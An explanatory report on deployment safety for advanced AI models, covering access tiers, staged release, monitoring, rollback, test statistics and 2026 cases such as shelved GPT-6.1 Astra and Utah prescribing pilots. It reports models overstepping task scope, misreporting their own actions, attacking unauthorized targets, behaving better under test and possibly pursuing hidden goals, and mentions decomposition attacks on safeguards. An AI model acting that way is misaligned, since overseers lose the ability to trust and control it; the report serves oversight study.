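# Deployment safety for advanced AI: controls that keep working after release

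## What deployment safety means

Deployment safety is the work of keeping an AI system's risks acceptable while people are using it. It covers how a company limits who may use the system and for what, monitors that use, and responds when something goes wrong, as well as the rules that software enforces on the system as it runs.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment as putting a system into operational use, including use by the developing company itself, private customers or the public. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models together with what developers build around them, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, and ChatGPT is a system. The difference matters because many safeguards, meaning measures that reduce the chance or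 size of harm, act on the system without changing the model. For example, a company can tighten a filter or withdraw a tool without retraining anything.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests what a system can do and how it behaves, to inform the decision about whether to release it. Its evidence comes from a version that the public does not yet have. Deployment safety, by contrast, continues for as long as anyone uses the system. Throughout that time, somebody has to know which conditions keep the risk acceptable, check that they still hold, and have the authority and technical means to act when they don't.

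Suppose a company releases a model based on tests in which the model had no web access, ran behind a filter, and answered a limited number of requests per user per hour. Each of these conditions is an operating assumption, meaning that the test results depend on it. If the company later adds web browsing or lifts the hourly limit, the tests no longer describe the system in use, though the original release decision may still have been right.

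### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision before release

OpenAI made a pre-release safety decision in September 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about the authorized scope of a task and the other about how the model reported its own actions.

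According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behavior. NPR, carrying an Associated Press story, called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had scrapped the release. On November 17 OpenAI published safety results for a later Astra model, GPT-6.2.

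The decision kept one model away from customers but did nothing about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Somebody still had to monitor that model and decide what to do if it also overstepped its instructions. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't settle what the developer's own staff may do with it. On this point, Jain told reporters that the company wanted its development to be safe internally as well as after release.

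People also disagree about who should decide. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but argues that a private company should not judge whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The argument seems at least as strong after release. Outside evaluators can test a model before launch if the company gives them access, but once the model is in use, much of the relevant evidence is customers' requests and the system's responses, which are stored on the company's servers.

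### A loosely used term

Companies use the phrase "deployment safety" for work done after a model's release, and often for work done before it. The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI run jointly, for example, governs pre-deployment evaluation as defined above. Microsoft (2023), in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, traces the Board's processes to 2021 and describes them as a pre-release review. The two companies set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one goes to the Board before its first release or downstream deployment. Their teams document how they identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where they think it appropriate, evaluations by third parties. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft then separately reviews the model as built into a product,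 also before launch.

*Deployment safety* is also the name of an OpenAI website that presents the company's technical work on making its systems safe, including how deployed models perform in evaluations. Of eight updates listed there in the fall of 2026, six were system cards (documents in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards) or additions to them. The other two were a model card for an image classifier and an October update on two GPT-6 models already on the market. OpenAI publishes its content moderation figures in separate transparency reports.

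Not all of this material is pre-release. Several of the additions cover changes to models that customers were already using, and the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include a change log, a part on safeguards and a part on the model's deployment inside OpenAI. Still, most of the contents list is evaluations. A reader can learn a good deal from a long system card about how a model behaved under test, but less about whether anyone would notice a problem after release and be able to fix it within a month or so.

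In legal texts, "deploy" can mean more than public or commercial release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read this way. Some definitions explicitly include a company's internal use.

Deployment safety here means the safety work that starts when a system goes into real use, whether by the public, selected customers or the developer's own employees, and continues for as long as the system is used. Pre-release review matters here mainly as the source of the operating assumptions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) has a similar starting point and plans for two situations that can still arise after such a review: a company releases a very dangerous model, or a model already in use becomes very dangerous. The second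 can happen without any change to the model if users find a new way to build on it.

### Who holds the model

How much of this work a developer can do depends on where the model runs and who has its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and alter. For deployment safety, three situations cover most cases.

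- A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so users reach it only through an interface; the developer can inspect requests, refuse them, change the model or switch it off.
- Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and alter; the developer keeps almost no control, since it cannot recall the copies.
- A model in use only inside the developer's own company stays under that company's full technical control, with little or no outside view of how the company exercises it.

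These categories overlap somewhat. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own data, which gives those customers part of the control. A partner that hosts the model may also hold its weights, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to handle such arrangements carefully. They exclude open models from their framework because they consider the restrictions they discuss largely unenforceable for those models.

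A company can most easily have technical control of a model without good governance when it uses the model internally. The internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the public one, and the company may use it for its most valuable task, AI research. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. That finding is somewhat out of date, since OpenAI now gives the subject its own part of a system card, though publishing an account is a modest form of governance. Full technical control also depends on the model not working around it. One scenario that worries Stix and colleagues is a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors.

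### Prevent, detect, correct

Controls are easier to compare when sorted by what they do about a harmful event. Preventive controls stop the event from happening, detective controls reveal that it is happening or has happened, and corrective controls limit the damage and make a repeat less likely. Most controls have one main function, with some overlap.

| Control | Main function | How it works |
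|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Prevent | The developer decides who may use the system, which features they get and how often. An access tier is a level of permitted use tied to who the user is and what they have shown about themselves. |
| Staged release | Prevent, detect | The developer opens the system to successive groups of users and widens access only when the earlier stage has gone well. |
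| Gradual rollout | Prevent, detect | The developer sends a small share of traffic to a new version first and raises the share step by step. |
| Runtime enforcement | Prevent | Software checks each action of the running system against fixed rules and blocks those that break them. |
| Monitoring | Detect | People or software examine requests, outputs and actions for signs of misuse or malfunction. |
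| Deployment correction | Correct | The developer restricts a system already in use, with measures that run from blocking one user to shutting the model down. |
| Rollback | Correct | The developer replaces the running version with an earlier one. |

The two main preventive controls act at different times. Access limits apply before the user types anything, and they restrict who can use the system or which features are available. Runtime enforcement applies when the system tries to act. For example, when an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) tries to delete a file, the software checks the attempt against its rules and allows or blocks it. The rules can cover only what someone thought to write down. Monitoring can detect problems that no rule anticipated, but often only after they have happened, and detection alone doesn't prevent or fix them.

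Rolling back to an earlier version of a model works only if someone has detected the fault and the earlier version doesn't share it. Rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending emails.

Bengio and colleagues call monitoring and control during deployment a second line of defense, after training that makes the model itself safer. Microsoft's 2023 launch of the chatbot Bing Chat combined several of these measures. Microsoft opened the product in stages so it could address problems before a wider release, capped the number of exchanges per session because long conversations tended to drift, and filtered the outputs. Testers kept attacking the system after launch, and the company used their findings to improve it. The cap and filters are meant to prevent problems, the continued attacks to detect them, and the resulting changes to correct them. Microsoft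 gives no figures for the effect of these steps, so the case illustrates the scheme but is weak evidence that it works.

A fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues shows how the functions depend on each other. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests customers may send its model per hour. The old limit had cut off automated agents after a few minutes. Now the agents run freely, startups sell them widely, and journalists eventually discover that a political group has used them in a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company's security team learns of this from the press. It restores the hourly limit for everyone except pre-approved customers with safety-critical uses, and spends several months identifying the culprits and adding restrictions before lifting the limit again.

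The same hourly limit served as prevention before the incident and as correction after it, so what a control does depends partly on when someone applies it. The company's real mistake was arguably to loosen a preventive control before it had any monitoring that could show the consequences, which it learned about from a newspaper. Because the company hosted the model, it could restore the limit, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

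### Residual risk and formal guarantees

Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. Calling a system acceptably safe means accepting its residual risk for a particular use. The usual way to defend that judgment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Because the argument depends on the setting, a safety case for a chatbot with no tools does not carry over to the same model once it can send email or spend money, so someone has to notice the change and make the argument again.

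Formal guarantees offer stronger assurance, but they also depend on the setting. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. To conclude that the running system has the property, one must also know that the assumptions hold, and they usually include facts about the world that no proof can settle. For example, a proof might show that an agent never changes files outside one folder, assuming that every change passes through a certain checking program. If an engineer later gives the agent a database tool that bypasses the checker, the proof is still valid, but its assumption is now false and the agent can alter whatever the tool can reach. Bengio and colleagues point out that proofs of safety for AI models assume that the context of testing matches the context of deployment. That assumption can fail during operation, so even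 a proven system needs somebody to check its assumptions while it runs and a way to restrict it when they no longer hold.

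## What testing before release cannot show

Pre-deployment tests give evidence about one version of a system, on inputs the testers chose, over a limited number of trials. After release, users send the system far more requests, and different ones, often through software that didn't exist during testing. Part of the resulting uncertainty is statistical and can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

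### Two sources of later risk

O'Brien and colleagues say that risks appear after release either because the tests missed them or because someone improved the performance of a model already in use.

Tests miss dangers partly because the methods are new and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can check. Some dangers appear only in settings that the test lacks, such as when the model interacts badly with another company's system. Others develop over time, as people work out new ways to misuse the model. A model may also recognize a test and behave better during it than it would in real use.

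The second source includes new tools, new software for running models as agents, and automated ways to find better prompts. The fictional company that raised its hourly limit faced this kind of risk. Developers also add risk if they release a series of small updates without assessing each one. Such changes can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to develop.

All this is hard to plan for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the other software around them. It adds that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

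OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better prompting and scaffolding (software that helps the model plan and use tools) can bring out abilities that the test did not.

If a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, a low score cannot by itself show that the model is below a danger threshold. OpenAI still uses some evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, so it adds safety margins. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. This record is close to a list of operating assumptions, but it can't include conditions that nobody foresaw.

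### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers try n requests drawn independently from the same mix that users will send. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely. To get a bound with 95% confidence, find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

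(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than one time in 20.

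A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If people use it 10 million times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. The company would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day.

Strictly speaking, the count of passed tests restarts whenever the company changes the model. If test number 9,000 fails and engineers retrain the model to fix the fault, the 8,999 earlier passes are evidence about the old version. The company could reasonably carry some of that evidence over, but only to the extent that it believes the fix changed nothing else.

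The same arithmetic helps an attacker. If a request produces a forbidden answer one time in 1,000, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass, but an attacker who tries it about 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the answer.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Engineers faced this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models existed. Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of it. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered the failure rates demanded of critical aircraft systems, around one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. With 1,000 machines running in parallel, it would still take more than three centuries.

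Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating future reliability from a run of clean trials. In the simplest version, an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m trials are also clean is roughly n/(n + m). A system that has run without failure for some period therefore has about an even chance of running that long again without failure. To be 99% sure that the next m trials will be clean, the observer needs about 99 times as many clean trials beforehand.

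For the system with 10,000 clean tests and 10 million uses a day, this gives an even chance of a failure within the first 10,000 uses, which take less than a minute and a half. An observer with good reason to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but the extra confidence has to come from something other than the tests, such as knowledge of the design.

The result applies fully to the failures that worry O'Brien and colleagues, any one of which could be a catastrophe. For other failures, it may matter less for AI than for aircraft. Most chatbot failures are tolerable, and a chatbot that gives a clumsy answer 3,000 times a day may be acceptable, which ordinary testing can establish. Automated tests of a chatbot are also cheap enough for a developer to run millions of them, although something still has to judge every answer correctly.

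### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only the count of passes and failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same number of test requests by measuring how close each one came to a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The paper calls a request's chance of producing the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability.

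Much of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually contain more extreme ones. The method predicts how fast the extremes grow:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
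3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

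Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous 1% of test requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous 0.1% reach 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when requests become ten times rarer. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by a third again at each further tenfold step, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, which would give a developer reason to worry even if testing had shown no failures.

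For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models from 2024, they made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results on much larger sets. Their baseline, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

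| Quantity forecast | Error, Gumbel method | Error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among all requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure when each request gets one answer (from 1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. A minority of large misses must therefore account for much of the average. When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the share within a factor of 10 was 86%. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and the Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

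The third row of the table covers small risks that add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single request was likely to cause a failure, so blocking the worst requests would not remove it.

Most of these figures are probabilities of one particular sentence or keyword, which are easy to compute but only a stand-in for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights, asked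 under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The forecasts of how often an instruction set would produce the bad choice had an average error of 1.05, against 4.10 for the baseline. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

The largest sets in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of requests, but checking would have cost too much. A fit to ten points is also sensitive to which requests were sampled, and a small sample may not reach the true extremes. The method can forecast only behavior that someone has already defined and can detect. It also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tests and that no attackers adapt to the model's answers. These assumptions seem weakest for deliberate misuse, the subject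 of the main experiment.

### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three makes the same assumption about distribution, and its bound can be badly wrong when that assumption is false. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 clean tests were long tasks in which the model worked as an agent, and the rest were short questions. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% on agent tasks (from the full formula, because the shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials). This hardly affected the overall bound, because agent tasks were a thousandth of the tests. Then the company launches a product with the same model that makes agent tasks a tenth of the 10 million daily uses. The same test results are now consistent with up to about 260,000 failures a day on agent tasks alone, compared with 3,000 in total under the original calculation.

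The tests may also not be independent. Testers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of basic requests. If 10,000 tests come from 100 templates, and versions of the same template tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to what 100 independent tests would provide. The bound is then about 3%, which is 100 times weaker.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If the person or program grading the answers catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. For subtle failures, such as plausible but wrong medical advice, perhaps nobody knows what share the grader catches.

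A developer can reduce the mismatch by drawing test requests from past use or a small beta test, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but past use does not include whatever users will invent next. Some statistical methods give guarantees under changing conditions, but they need further assumptions. The more direct approach is to keep collecting evidence from real use while limiting the harm a failure can do.

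### Supervised operation in Utah

Supervised operation means letting a system do real work while people check its decisions. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026 with Nolla Health, a startup whose AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. The AI examines photographs of the patient's face and the patient's questionnaire answers. The year-long pilot is open to adults and reduces supervision in stages.

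ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the three stages the company describes. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is passed to a clinician by the system.

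Other accounts differ somewhat. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the final sample is reviewed weekly. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

By the rule of three, a run of 100 patients without an error would put the error rate below about 3%, and a run of 500 below about 0.6%. Both bounds assume that the cases are independent, the physicians catch every error, the company does not change the system, and later patients resemble the early ones. The last assumption is more plausible here than in a pre-release test, because these are real patients who chose to use the service.

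The pilot allows some disagreement with physicians, however, so 3% and 0.6% are not bounds on the AI's disagreement rate. ABC News reports that to reach the next stage the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Exactly 95 agreements in 100 cases would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%, and 475 in 500 with a rate of up to about 7%. A system with a true disagreement rate of 8% would still meet the agreement target in the first stage nearly one time in five. These rates are not necessarily alarming, since two competent physicians may choose different creams for the same patient.

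The requirement of no serious adverse events does call for a clean run, so the rule of three applies. But in the first stage physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone, so a clean record there is evidence about the AI and two physicians together. Only the second stage tests whether patients stay safe when the AI prescribes alone, and by then the physicians can discover a mistake but can't prevent it. The basic trade-off in supervised operation is that the first stage is safer but does little to reduce the physicians' work, which is one of the program's aims.

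The pilot also limits how far real use can drift from the tested use. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the AI can choose only among treatments approved in advance, and the program excludes oral medicines and severe acne. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the state's contract with the company, binds the company to a written safety protocol that can change only if all parties sign. It also lets the company share data with auditors whom the state has vetted. KSL reports that Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, but a clean record with adults would be little evidence that the AI is safe for teenagers.

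A program that covers more drugs needs more evidence. Utah has a separate pilot in which an AI made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate would be about 0.24%. But if each patient had one drug and the drugs were spread evenly across patients, each drug would have only six or seven cases. The AI could then be wrong more than a third of the time on one drug without any errors appearing in the reviews.

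Once Nolla's pilot reaches its third stage, most prescriptions will get no routine review. If the 10% sample is random, each mistake has a 10% chance of being in it, and the AI would have to make about 29 mistakes before there was a 95% chance that the sample included at least one. Mistakes that cause side effects should be found sooner, because a physician reviews every case in which a patient reports a side effect.

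## Limits on access, and where they stop working

An access limit reduces the number of people who can bring out a dangerous ability that testing missed, or one that the developer knows about but can't remove. Utah's acne pilot restricts access mainly to protect patients, whereas developers of general-purpose models usually do so to protect other people from the user.

### From applicant to approved user

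A developer establishes who the user is, places them in an access tier, and switches on the features and volumes that the tier allows. It later reviews the account and removes it if necessary. Daybreak, OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity work, follows this sequence. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and register a hardware key, a small physical device used for signing in. Approved applicants enter a tier called Daybreak Blue, where several models refuse fewer security requests. In OpenAI's coding tool, the looser setting is off until the user turns it on, so their other work runs under the ordinary safeguards. Individuals who already had access had until October 1, 2026 to adopt a hardware key or lose that access.

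Developers usually combine several kinds of limit, because each addresses a different threat.

| Limit | Threat it addresses | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Anonymous misuse, and banned users who return under a new name | They steal or borrow an identity, or have a clean record until their first offense. |
| Approved-user list | Anyone the developer has no particular reason to trust | They break into an approved organization, or get a job there. |
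| Rate limit | Attacks that take many attempts, and automated use on a large scale | They spread the work over many accounts. |
| Feature limit | Misuse that needs a particular tool or setting | They rebuild the feature outside the developer's system. |
| Contract term | Resale and unauthorized use by customers with something to lose | They break the contract and hope that nobody notices. |

Rate limits depend heavily on identity checks. Under a cap of 50 attempts a day, an attack that needs 3,000 attempts takes 60 days on one account, which gives the developer time to notice. An attacker with 100 accounts can finish within a day.

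Feature limits often restrict fine-tuning. Training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the developer documentation for the program's higher tier, rules out fine-tuning and sets the request cap by the customer's usage tier.

Contract terms add little protection against criminals. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or to test systems without authorization. These terms should restrain a consulting firm, but not a ransomware gang using the firm's login.

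### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI carried out the best-known early staged release in 2019. That February it published the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the largest because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published their own model of the same size.

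Each stage put weights online permanently, so OpenAI could delay the next stage but could not undo the last one. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed an alternative in which the developer lets people use a model without handing it over. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the model and prevent them from getting around those restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud services do this better than software running on the user's own hardware.

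With a hosted model, a developer can widen access in stages and narrow it again. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical order: a small group under strict monitoring agreements, then verified commercial customers, then researchers, and eventually the public. Each stage is supposed to provide evidence about whether the next is safe. But the developer trusts the early users, so a first stage without incidents reveals little about what untrusted users will try.

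### Who got access in 2026, and on what evidence

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, and withheld it from everyone else. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The program, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 participants. In June Anthropic added 150 organizations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic seems to have chosen participants mainly for the importance of the systems they defend.

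On October 6 Anthropic reorganized this access into three tiers that security teams can apply for. The tiers are called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026). All three include Mythos 5.1, so they presumably differ in which requests the safeguards block. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

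OpenAI had introduced its own tiers on August 10, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes filters that sit outside the model, but the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Daybreak Red offers models trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the tiers on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% in the Blue tier, so Blue hardly differs from ordinary access for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

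Only organizations can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. OpenAI asks applicants about their security capabilities and planned work, and considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 under tighter terms. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company rated it Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its risk framework, and offered it first to selected customers in the Red tier, with the rest of the tier to get access over the following weeks. By default, requests through the programming interface must come from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a thief who copies a customer's access key can't use it from an unapproved network.

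Google launched its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders on September 2. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms as the priorities, and reports more than 650 partners. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, participants may give access only to their internal security teams, and must track which employees use it and how.

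Later that month Google restricted a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A small group of testers working on cyber defense got it first. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were next, with no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). On October 13, after 13 days of restricted access, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*).

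Restricting access to GPT-6 Cyber may protect less than it appears to. OpenAI says the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps. Astra is available without special approval, under standard safeguards. If Irregular is right, the main difference is that Cyber refuses fewer requests, and someone who can trick Astra into dropping its refusals would get much of the same ability without applying for access.

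Vetting users also doesn't keep the model itself within authorized limits. In July, OpenAI agents in a test environment broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorized targets, then tested it with deliberately vulnerable services nearby. Without safety instructions, the model attacked an unauthorized target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

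### The same request, for defense or attack

O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in system code takes the same reasoning as writing an attack that exploits it. One request in OpenAI's August comparison was for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, could use such a program to show how far an intruder would get, and a criminal could use it to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused it with or without its filters.

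The dual-use problem is that a security tester and a criminal can send the same request. A safeguard that looks only at the request has to treat them alike, so wherever the developer sets the threshold, it refuses some honest users and helps some dishonest ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

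Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes to settle the matter with evidence from outside the conversation. Users can easily lie about their purpose in a prompt, but they have more trouble faking a position at a research institute. The system would work as follows:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
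2. A classifier checks the model's answer and decides whether it falls into one of these categories.
3. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and either lets the answer continue or stops it.

Most uses would need no verification, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. For high-risk categories, outside firms would confirm the user's organizational email address and affiliation. The system would allow borderline answers with extra logging. Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model, as small specialist modules that switch on when the model needs dangerous knowledge. This part is theoretical and has no experimental support.

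The proposal is strongest against casual misuse, because most people who might ask for dangerous help have no institution to vouch for them. It is less convincing against what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. To stop these attacks, the system has to demand credentials for questions at this level, which biology students ask all the time. But Wybitul's suggested starting point restricts only material beyond the most basic textbooks, so it might leave many of these questions unrestricted.

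Credentials also show who someone is, but they are only weak evidence of what that person intends. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and that a check rejects 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones (invented figures). Out of 100,000 applicants, the check admits 5 of the 100 malicious ones and turns away about 10,000 honest people. This twentyfold reduction is valuable if each malicious user can do only limited harm, but it is not enough if one user could cause a catastrophe, so the developer still has to monitor the people it admits.

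### Stolen accounts, privacy and small defenders

A restricted program can leak even if every approved user is honest. Google has more than 650 partners. Suppose each gives access to 20 employees, for 13,000 logins in all, and thieves take over one login in 1,000 each year. That would mean an average of 13 stolen logins a year, and the chance of a year without any would be about one in 440,000. If hardware keys cut the theft rate to one in 100,000, the chance of at least one theft in a year falls to about 12%. Stronger sign-in rules can therefore greatly reduce the risk of stolen logins, but they don't stop an employee from running requests for a friend, or malware from using a session that is already open.

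Verification reduces users' privacy because the developer, or a firm it hires, collects identity documents and learns who is working on which security problems. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may want to monitor users who are given reduced safeguards more closely, but also says that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for classified or otherwise sensitive work. Developers may therefore be least able to monitor the people with the best reasons for access.

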